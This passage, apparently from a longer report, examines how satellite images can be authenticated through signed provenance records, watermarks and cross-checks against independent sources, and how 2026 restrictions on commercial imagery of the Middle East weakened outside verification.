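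The newer SITH (Satellite Image Authenticity) project would let every organisation that handles an image sign its data using only hash functions, without key pairs. According to ESA's *SITH* page, an image typically passes through dozens of organisations whose security varies. SITH's developers consider their approach easier to set up and more resistant to future quantum computers, which could break RSA. Users could trace an image back through each processing step and check the organisations involved against a list of those they trust.

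SITH would also rate the trustworthiness of those organisations using background checks and certifications. This could help an aid agency that has never dealt with a supplier, though the agency would be relying on whoever does the rating. ESA lists the project as ongoing, but the latest published status, from March 2025, describes early design work such as user requirements and a first sketch of the interface, so agencies can't plan to use it yet.

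Trace4EO, which ESA also funds, began in June 2025. According to the project's *Revolutionizing Earth Observation Data Provenance Management*, its partners are building an open-source prototype, and by October 2025 they had settled the requirements and were about to start full development. In *Trace4EO*, Grzybowski, Lõhmus and colleagues argue that standard metadata describes a dataset but not what happened to it during processing. Their system would enter every processing event in a public log, with a fingerprint for every input. It would also record which AI model produced a result and which earlier model that one was adapted from. If a damage map turned out to be wrong, an agency could then find the other maps that came from the same model.

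A provider can sign a second, different version of an image and quietly withdraw the first, and both signatures will be valid. If the provider has to enter each version in a public log that it does not control, outsiders can see that there were two.

Each of these projects covers part of the problem, and the industry has no common method. EO Veracity, another ESA-funded project, started in September 2025 to develop one. In April 2026, it was still identifying the points where someone could interfere with the data and inviting others to contribute (Tourret, 2026, *Advancing Earth Observation Veracity*).

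### C2PA and published pictures

Newsrooms are more likely to encounter a standard for photographs, video and other media developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Its records are publicly called Content Credentials. In October 2023, Leica began selling the first consumer camera that produced them, and Adobe's editing programs and some AI image generators now add them too, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

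A C2PA record, or manifest, is a signed set of statements about a file, such as "captured by this camera" or "generated by AI", together with the file's fingerprint. C2PA's implementation guidance gives the example of a newspaper that crops a photographer's picture. The editing program creates a new manifest that lists the crop and identifies the original photograph as an "ingredient", so a reader can follow the history back to the camera.

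The reader still has to trust the editor. The camera's signature doesn't match the cropped image, so the editor signs the new version, and *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) notes that the standard assumes the editor is honest. The guidance also allows a publisher, in some cases, to replace the whole history with its own publishing details. The resulting record can be valid but omit everything that happened before publication.

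Experts disagree about how far to rely on C2PA today. The US Department of Defense's January 2025 guidance, *Content Credentials*, presents it as a way to establish where media came from and how it was edited. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, including a researcher from the US National Security Agency, concluded in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) that it should not be used yet for journalism or legal evidence. They found that timestamps could change without any warning to the user, and that the signature doesn't always protect the recorded location.

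In one example, somebody showed that a Nikon camera would sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon cancelled the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved checking tool still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, but neither showed the cancellation. In another case, a picture from an Arizona election office passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Such a failure would be a serious problem for damage mapping, which often needs a "before" image that is several years old.

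Young and colleagues are more optimistic, though Microsoft helped found C2PA and has an interest in its success. They think high confidence is possible when secure hardware creates the signature, but not with a conventional offline camera. Version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, introduced security levels for signers, so a checking tool could tell a well-protected camera from a poorly protected one. Golaszewski and colleagues say this version also adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

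The schemes ask users to trust different people:

| Approach | What it records | Whom the user has to trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary metadata | Satellite, time, place | Everyone who handled the file | Standard practice |
| Satellogic's signatures | Every file in a delivery | Satellogic | In use since September 2025 |
| Copernicus Traceability Service | A product's creation, copies, withdrawal and inputs | The log's operator and the organisations it admits | In operation |
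| C2PA | Origin and edits of a media file | The signer and the authority that certified it | In use, with known security flaws |
| SITH | Each processing step, with ratings of providers | The service and its ratings | Early design in March 2025 |
| Trace4EO | Every processing event and input | Whoever confirms signers' identities | Prototype in development |

### What a watermark can show

An invisible watermark is a slight change to the picture itself that software can detect later. Google adds one called SynthID to images from its AI tools. When people criticised its short-lived image generator in Google Earth, the company said that every picture carried the mark, and that anyone unsure about an image could check it with the Gemini app or Google Lens.

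The Federation of American Scientists replied that researchers had quickly disproved this. It gave no failure rate, so it is unclear how often the check would fail. It also objected that Google was leaving the public to check images, and that a casual viewer would not run a suspicious picture through a detector. This objection would hold even if the detector never failed. Google's tool did find SynthID in the Bahrain forgery, but the image still spread widely.

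A detected watermark is good evidence that an AI tool helped make an image. But watermarks can't authenticate genuine satellite images, because an image with no detected watermark may still be forged. The forger may have used another company's tool, or the detector may have missed the mark.

Even a detected watermark doesn't show that the event was invented. If an AI program coloured Vantor's picture of the burning ship at Konarak and added a watermark, a detector would correctly flag the image even though the ship really was on fire. Young and colleagues warn that people can also exploit watermarks and provenance records to make authentic pictures look synthetic. They suggest pairing a watermark with a signed record, so that the watermark leads to the record if the two are separated. They also advise companies to add safeguards before making watermark detectors public, which fits poorly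 with Google's advice that people check for themselves.

### What a valid record leaves open

C2PA's explainer defines authenticity as a set of facts about digital content that users can verify "as not having been tampered with". This is narrower than the everyday meaning, so an image can be authentic in this sense and still mislead viewers.

A signature can show that an image hasn't changed since it was signed, but the image may still mislead. The scene itself may be deceptive, like the warplanes that the US parked in southern Israel as a distraction, or the sensor may have recorded a false signal.

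Provenance records can't show that an image is genuine if its provider is dishonest. Russia's Ministry of Defence could have signed its fabricated MH17 images, and they would have passed every provenance check. The signature would only have proved that the ministry was the source, which has some value because the ministry couldn't later have blamed an impostor.

An AI model may misread a genuine image, as the US Air Force's experimental missile-recognition model did. A signed record of the input would not have prevented that error.

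Provenance records help with some common deceptions. If MizarVision had signed its images and published its key, the impostor who posted as the company could not have produced its signature. A trustworthy capture date would expose an old flood picture presented as new, provided the viewer checks the date. Test systems could also sign their data with a key of their own, so that live displays could reject it automatically and avoid a false alarm like NORAD's in 1979.

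### When there is no record

Most pictures that reach a newsroom through social media have no valid provenance record. C2PA is voluntary, and its guidance acknowledges that platforms routinely remove or damage the records when they process uploads. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that a record is evidence when present, but that a missing record does not show whether an image is genuine.

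How much a missing record means depends on how many genuine images have one. Suppose that a share *p* of all images are fake, that a share *r* of genuine images have valid records, and that no fakes do. Then

share of images without a record that are fake = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)).

If 10 in every 1,000 images are fake, and 5 percent of the genuine images but none of the fakes have provenance records, about 1 percent of the images without records are fake, almost the same share as among all images. If 95 percent of genuine images had records, the share would rise to about 17 percent, so most images without records would still be genuine.

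People may nevertheless treat a missing record as a sign of forgery. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that its absence can lower trust in a picture, and Young and colleagues want the industry to prevent the public from dismissing authentic media for this reason. This is most likely to affect people without the newest equipment, such as a resident who photographs a bombed street with an old phone. Some people have already dismissed the genuine photograph of the graves in Minab, and if records become common, a missing one could become another excuse for dismissing such pictures.

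When an agency gets all its images directly from an operator that signs every delivery, *r* is 100 percent. A file without a valid signature is then damaged, altered or from somewhere else, and the agency should refuse it until it finds out which. Signed records therefore work much better for data supplied directly to AI systems than for pictures on social media.

### Who holds the keys, and who can lean on them?

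A signature is only as trustworthy as the person who controls the private key. If an intruder steals the key, forged images will pass every check until the owner cancels it and users' software registers the cancellation, which did not happen reliably in the Nikon case. The user also needs the right public key. If it arrives in the same message as the image, an impostor could have supplied both.

Satellogic publishes its own public key, so its customers depend on the company and its website. C2PA relies on certificate authorities, companies that confirm who a signer is, and keeps a list of those it accepts. It recently added Irdeto, a video security company, according to Advanced Television's *Irdeto joins C2PA* (2026). A newsroom that sees a valid credential is therefore trusting the signer, the authority and C2PA's choice of authorities. Trace4EO plans to use certificates that expire quickly,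 so there would be no long-lived key to steal. Attackers would then have more reason to target whoever confirms the signers' identities.

Governments can put pressure on the people who hold the signing keys. After the missile strike on the school in Minab, investigative reporters used satellite images and videos to find out who was responsible. By 6 April 2026, Planet was withholding all its images of the Middle East from the public indefinitely at the US government's request, and Vantor was also limiting access, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN, 2026). Many news organisations had by then reported that a US military investigation found the United States responsible for the strike. The request covered the whole region, and a government at war has other reasons to keep such images from an enemy. But it prevented outsiders from getting new images from one of the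 main companies that could show what American forces had hit.

Signed provenance records can show that someone changed an image, but not that a company never released one. A complete public log of every image captured would at least reveal that the unreleased image existed, but the log could still have gaps if the operator decides what to enter.

Government pressure could also produce a false image. If a government persuaded a satellite company to retouch an image of a missile silo, as the federation fears, the company would sign the altered image with its real key, and the signature check would pass. If an outside log already had an entry for the raw data, the retouched image would not match it, and the company would have to invent a processing step to explain the difference. Someone with access to the raw data could expose the lie by repeating that step. But operators seldom release raw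 data, so outsiders would probably need to compare the image with one from a satellite that the same government could not control.

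## Does checking against other sources hold up?

A forger who alters one image rarely controls everything else that recorded the same place, so another satellite, a radar pass, a ship's broadcast or a witness can expose a forgery that looks perfect. Cross-checking can also catch a false caption or a dishonest provider, which a signed provenance record can't. But it only works if the second source is independent of the first and arrives before someone has to act.

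### The Niamey airport image

Vantor could test the fake picture of a burning terminal at Niamey's airport because its GeoEye-1 satellite had photographed the airport on the day of the attack, 29 January 2026. According to SpaceNews, the company compared ground features in the two pictures and found that the online one showed a different airport, with AI-generated smoke and fires.

The wrong layout was better evidence than the absence of a fire would have been. A fire can go out before a satellite passes or start afterward, so a picture of an intact terminal doesn't prove that nothing burned that day. The layout of runways and buildings doesn't change in a day, so Vantor could check it without knowing when the supposed fire had started.

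The check would have been harder if the forger had started from a real image of Niamey, as the Bahrain forger did with the naval base. The layout would then have matched, and Vantor would have needed a sharp image from after the supposed fire to show that the terminal had no burn marks.

Vantor sells satellite images, so it benefits from stories in which its images expose fakes. But other people can repeat the comparison, because Getty Images sells one of Vantor's pictures of the runway from that day (*Niamey Airport And Military Bases After Attack*, 2026).

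### Orbits, radar, ships and witnesses

If someone says which satellite took an image and when, anyone can check whether the satellite was overhead. Luke Fischer, who runs the image marketplace SkyFi, told SpaceNews that this can be done with the satellite's two-line element, a short set of numbers that describes its orbit. Software uses these numbers to calculate where the satellite was at a given minute. An imaging satellite in low orbit covers about 7 kilometres of ground per second, so if the stated time is wrong by ten minutes, the satellite was about 4,000 kilometres from the place in the image at that time.

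Checking whether the named satellite was over the area at the stated time takes minutes and needs no new image. A match shows only that the satellite could have taken the picture, and the check can't be run on the many social media posts that name neither a satellite nor a time.

Radar can test a claim about damage without relying on how the scene looks. On 7 April 2026 Bellingcat released a map of probable damage across Iran and the Gulf, made from Sentinel-1 radar data. MiGFlug's *When Satellites Go Dark, Radar Sees Through* (2026) describes the method as a pixel-wise t-test, a statistical test of whether the radar echoes at each pixel before and after a date differ by more than their usual variation.

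Radar of this kind can show that something changed, but usually not what was hit or which weapon was used. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) describes a 2023 tool that monitors destruction in Gaza using European images alongside sharper American ones. Without the sharper images, investigators find it harder to identify the type of building and the weapon.

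Analysts can check ship broadcasts and satellite images against each other. Ursa Space Systems, a US analytics company, compares optical and radar images with ships' AIS broadcast positions and public reports for its customers. Bellingcat has used Planet's images to follow ships that smuggle stolen grain and often hide or falsify their positions, according to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026).

Reports from the ground can supply details that satellites can't. After the strike on the school in Minab, investigators used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had hit it, and videos to identify the type of missile, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

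The *Washington Post* checked satellite images released by Iran, which had an obvious reason to exaggerate. The images showed more than a hundred strikes on sites used by the US and its partners. Reporters overlaid them on the latest high-resolution Planet images available and on lower-resolution ones from the European Union's Copernicus satellites. The comparison suggested the Iranian images were genuine. CJR reports that the *Post* counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 US military sites, far more than anyone had publicly acknowledged.

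The *Post*'s result is persuasive because neither Planet nor the EU had a motive to invent damage in Iran's favour. In older Planet images, the reporters also found ten damaged structures that Iran's images did not show, so the Iranian set was incomplete and also served Iran's interests. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, said that newer Planet images would have allowed a more precise analysis and full confidence that the Iranian images were legitimate.

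### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose two sources are each wrong 1 time in 100. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1 time in 10,000. But if half of each source's errors come from a shared cause, that cause alone makes both wrong 1 time in 200. The second source then only halves the risk instead of cutting it a hundredfold.

Engineers often write β for the share of errors that come from a shared cause. If each source is wrong with probability *q*, then approximately

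chance that both are wrong = β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)².

For three sources, the last term becomes a cube. With *q* at 1 in 100, the formula gives these results:

| Share of errors with a shared cause | Both of two sources wrong | All of three sources wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 930 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

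If 1 percent of a source's failures come from a cause it shares with a second source, the chance that both fail together doubles. Once that share reaches 10 percent, a third source exposed to the same cause adds almost no protection. An agency therefore gains more from finding a separate source than from collecting more of the same kind.

A mediocre source can also be a better check than a good one if its errors are independent of the first source's. If the first source is wrong 1 time in 100 and an independent second source is wrong 1 time in 10, both are wrong 1 time in 1,000. If the second source is instead wrong only 1 time in 100 but shares half its errors with the first, both are wrong 1 time in 200, which is five times as often. This is why the *Post*'s comparison with blurry Copernicus images was worth making.

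When independent sources are wrong, they tend to be wrong in different ways, so an analyst may notice that they conflict. Sources with a shared fault usually agree, which makes the false reading more convincing.

The arithmetic only covers accidental errors, but an adversary chooses what to corrupt. The strength of a comparison then depends on whether the same adversary could have tampered with both sources. A forger who posts a picture on X has no access to the Sentinel-1 archive, so comparing the picture with Sentinel-1 radar data is a strong check. Comparing images from several satellite companies is much weaker protection against a government that can influence those companies.

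Cross-checking produces false alarms too. If two independent sources are each wrong 1 time in 100, they disagree about 2 times in 100. A team that compared 1,000 pairs would have about 20 conflicts to resolve, even if nobody had forged anything.

### Where supposedly separate sources overlap

Resellers such as Soar and Up42 offer pictures from many satellite operators, so an analyst who buys from both may receive the same capture twice. To establish that two images are independent, the analyst has to find out which satellite took each one, and when.

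A shared base map can cause a similar mistake. Someone who makes a forgery from a Google Earth view starts with the correct streets and buildings, so comparing it with Google Earth will confirm the place but not the damage. The Bahrain forgery failed this comparison only because it matched too well, down to the parked cars.

Two agencies that run the same public AI damage model on their own images will tend to make the same mistakes, so their maps may seem to confirm each other when both are wrong. Even if each agency retrains the model, the two versions may still share mistakes, since *ARMOR* found that aerial detectors kept the weakness of the public detector they were built on.

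Shared training data can have this effect even when the models differ. The nine damage models that Guo and colleagues tested all tended to miss isolated damaged buildings. If each missed 40 percent of these buildings and the misses were independent, all nine would miss the same one about once in 3,800. They almost certainly do so far more often, because their errors share a cause, which is that the models rely on neighbouring buildings.

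War can remove several sources at once. CJR reported that Iran blocked most Western media and imposed a near-total communications blackout, and that Gulf governments detained dozens of people while trying to suppress images of Iranian drone attacks. Witnesses therefore became harder to reach in the same months that satellite companies withheld their images.

### Models that combine optical and radar data

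Some systems give optical and radar data to a single model, which produces one answer. This can help when one sensor records nothing useful, such as when clouds hide the ground from an optical satellite. Developers can leave the optical image out of some training examples so that the model learns to work with radar alone.

A forged optical image is a harder problem than a missing one because it looks clear and complete, which gives the model no obvious signal to switch to radar. The model may also have learned to rely most on optical images if they were usually the more informative input during training.

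A forged image can outweigh genuine data from a second sensor. Suppose a forged optical image leads one model to report a 99 percent chance that a building is damaged, while a model reading genuine radar data reports 20 percent. If both models started from even odds, their reports amount to odds of 99 to 1 in favour of damage and 4 to 1 against. A system that treated them as independent evidence would multiply the odds and get about 25 to 1 in favour, or 96 percent. A plain average would give about 60 percent.

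A user who saw only "96 percent" would miss the conflict between the sensors, which would be obvious from the two separate readings. The radar data protects the decision only if the system keeps the disagreement visible, for example by reading each sensor separately and alerting an analyst when the answers differ.

Trained networks combine their inputs in more complicated ways than this, and some may cope much better. An agency can test its own system on known cases by altering one input, leaving the other untouched, and comparing the combined result with what each sensor gives alone. If the combined result is worse than the untouched sensor's, having a second sensor isn't providing redundancy.

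The two sensors can also share a supplier. The European Union distributes both Sentinel-1's radar data and Sentinel-2's optical images through Copernicus, so a restriction there can delay both.

### The 2026 limits on satellite images

Wood told SpaceNews that the abundance of commercial images makes it easy to expose a fake. That was true of Niamey in January 2026, but within weeks it was no longer true of the Middle East.

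At the start of the Iran war, images were available quickly. On 2 March, two days after the first strikes, CNN published a picture of a smoking operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the strike. Much of this early reporting used images from Planet, which has more than two hundred satellites and can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day.

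CJR sets out how Planet then restricted access:

| Date in 2026 | Restriction |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Four-day hold on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones |
| 11 March | Hold extended to 14 days and widened to all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
| 4 April | Indefinite hold on images taken after about 9 March, with case-by-case releases |

Planet said in March that it wanted to stop adversaries from using its images to target allied forces and civilians. Planet and Vantor told the *Washington Post* they were not acting on government orders, according to The Decoder. In April, Planet said the US government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold pictures, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. The company expected its policy to last until the end of the conflict, according to an email quoted by the Free Press Journal.

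Vantor, by contrast, says it sets its own controls and received no explicit request. Either way, companies have reason to comply, because the US government is their largest customer, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). Bill Greer, who used to work for Vantor's predecessor, told BBC Verify that when a company's biggest customer also regulates it, "the line between voluntary and involuntary gets very thin".

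US law lets the government order a licensed satellite company to withhold images, a power known as shutter control, but the government has never formally used it. Under a 2020 update to the law, restrictions are supposed to cover the smallest area and the shortest period necessary. Those limits probably offer little protection when a company agrees to a government request to withhold images.

Access has since improved. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on 5 July that Planet was restoring Middle East images, though Middle East Eye's *US satellite imagery restrictions leave journalists in the dark* (2026) still described serious gaps in late August. In October, Apollo Mapping told customers in its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the areas where sellers could not deliver sharp images had shrunk significantly as tensions eased. Militarnyi reported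 that Planet had restored part of its service by the end of November. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government.

The European Union also limited its free images. On 26 May, the US asked for a 24-hour delay on Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data for part of the Gulf of Oman. The Council of the European Union's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) granted the request on 13 July. The EU declared the decision void two weeks after publishing it.

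Delays seem to have continued without any public decision. Bellingcat found that since March, Copernicus had published images of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank with delays of more than 24 hours instead of within hours. It identified four affected zones, including the Gulf of Oman. On 5 November the EU confirmed that it was using restrictive measures but would not say where, according to AFP's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026).

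A journalist who lost access to Planet and turned to Copernicus might therefore have faced a second delay, which in at least one case the same government had requested. This common cause led to missing images, not false ones, but a forgery is harder to expose without a second image to compare it with.

### What the limits cost

There is a security argument for the limits. Todd Harrison, a former US Air Force captain now at the American Enterprise Institute, told BBC Verify that Iran had little satellite surveillance of its own and that Western commercial images would be enormously valuable for planning its strikes and judging their results. But CJR reported in May that there was no evidence Iran had used images from any American company. Iran also had other suppliers. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said Chinese and other competitors quickly offered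 images of the same places.

Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, thought a two-week delay already solved the targeting problem and doubted an indefinite hold was needed. His argument seems right for aircraft, ships and troops, which can move within days, but it is weaker for buildings, whose positions stay useful to an attacker for much longer.

The harm to outside checkers is better documented. Murphy reports in *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure* that Oxfam's staff could not reach water systems in Gaza, so it had used satellite images to see whether they still worked and then planned what equipment to bring in. The restrictions also covered Gaza.

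Christoph Koettl of the *New York Times* told Murphy that he could not tell cars and other vehicles apart in the European images he had to use instead. Sentinel-2 records about 10 metres per pixel at its sharpest, so a car is smaller than one pixel. Such images can test a claim that an oil depot burned down, but not a claim that three launchers were parked beside it.

The gap may also have helped forgers. Amir Farhand, founder of the mapping platform Soar, told BBC Verify that Soar had tracked a "massive spike" in fake satellite images during the war. He gave no count, and his company sells alternatives to Planet's images. DW concluded that fabricated images were filling the gap. The war itself would have increased the number of fakes, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the restrictions.

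Investigators adapted by finding other satellite images. Reuters reporters used three types of Copernicus satellite to identify a suspected oil spill near Kharg Island, and *New Lines Magazine* bought sharp images from Airbus, which charges in the low hundreds of dollars per image. Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, told GIJN that older images still help to locate photographs and videos. Without recent ones, he said, the team had to qualify its findings more carefully until it could get visual confirmation.

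### Is there time to check?

The investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that independent checking matters most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people are still disputing what happened. The restrictions made a great difference within that period:

| Source | Could it help within 72 hours? |
|---|---|
| Orbit records and older images | Yes, if they bear on the claim |
| Planet, normal service | Usually, with a pass about once a day |
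| Copernicus, normal service | Yes, if a satellite passes in time |
| Copernicus with a 24-hour delay | Only if it passes in the first 48 hours |
| Planet with a 4-day or 14-day hold | No |
| Planet with an indefinite hold | Only if it makes an exception |

Planet's first restriction was therefore long enough to rule out new images during Strick's 72 hours. Extending it to two weeks mostly affected slower work, such as counting damaged buildings.

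The shorter European delay still matters where satellites pass rarely. If a strike comes at a random point in Sentinel-1's cycle, the chance of a pass in the next 72 hours is 50 percent for a 6-day cycle and 25 percent for a 12-day cycle. With a 24-hour delay, only passes in the first 48 hours provide an image within that time, so the chances fall by a third, to about 33 and 17 percent. These figures don't include the time needed to process and read the image.

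Some decisions must be made in much less than 72 hours. In the false missile alarm of 1979, no one could have ordered a new image in time, and the officers relied on sensor data that was already reaching them. For decisions that fast, the independent source has to be running before the crisis starts.

A relief team usually has more time, but it may still have to act on one doubtful image. It can then choose a step that is reversible or produces new evidence, such as sending a small assessment team before a whole convoy. This takes hours, and if the image is genuine, people may be waiting for help in the meantime.

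Agencies can reduce the wait by arranging access to satellites in several countries in advance, and by keeping copies of recent images of places where they expect to work. Greer's non-profit, Common Space, wants to launch a satellite that would serve aid workers and journalists and be free from this kind of government pressure. As of May 2026, it still needed money to build the satellite and a country outside US control to license it.
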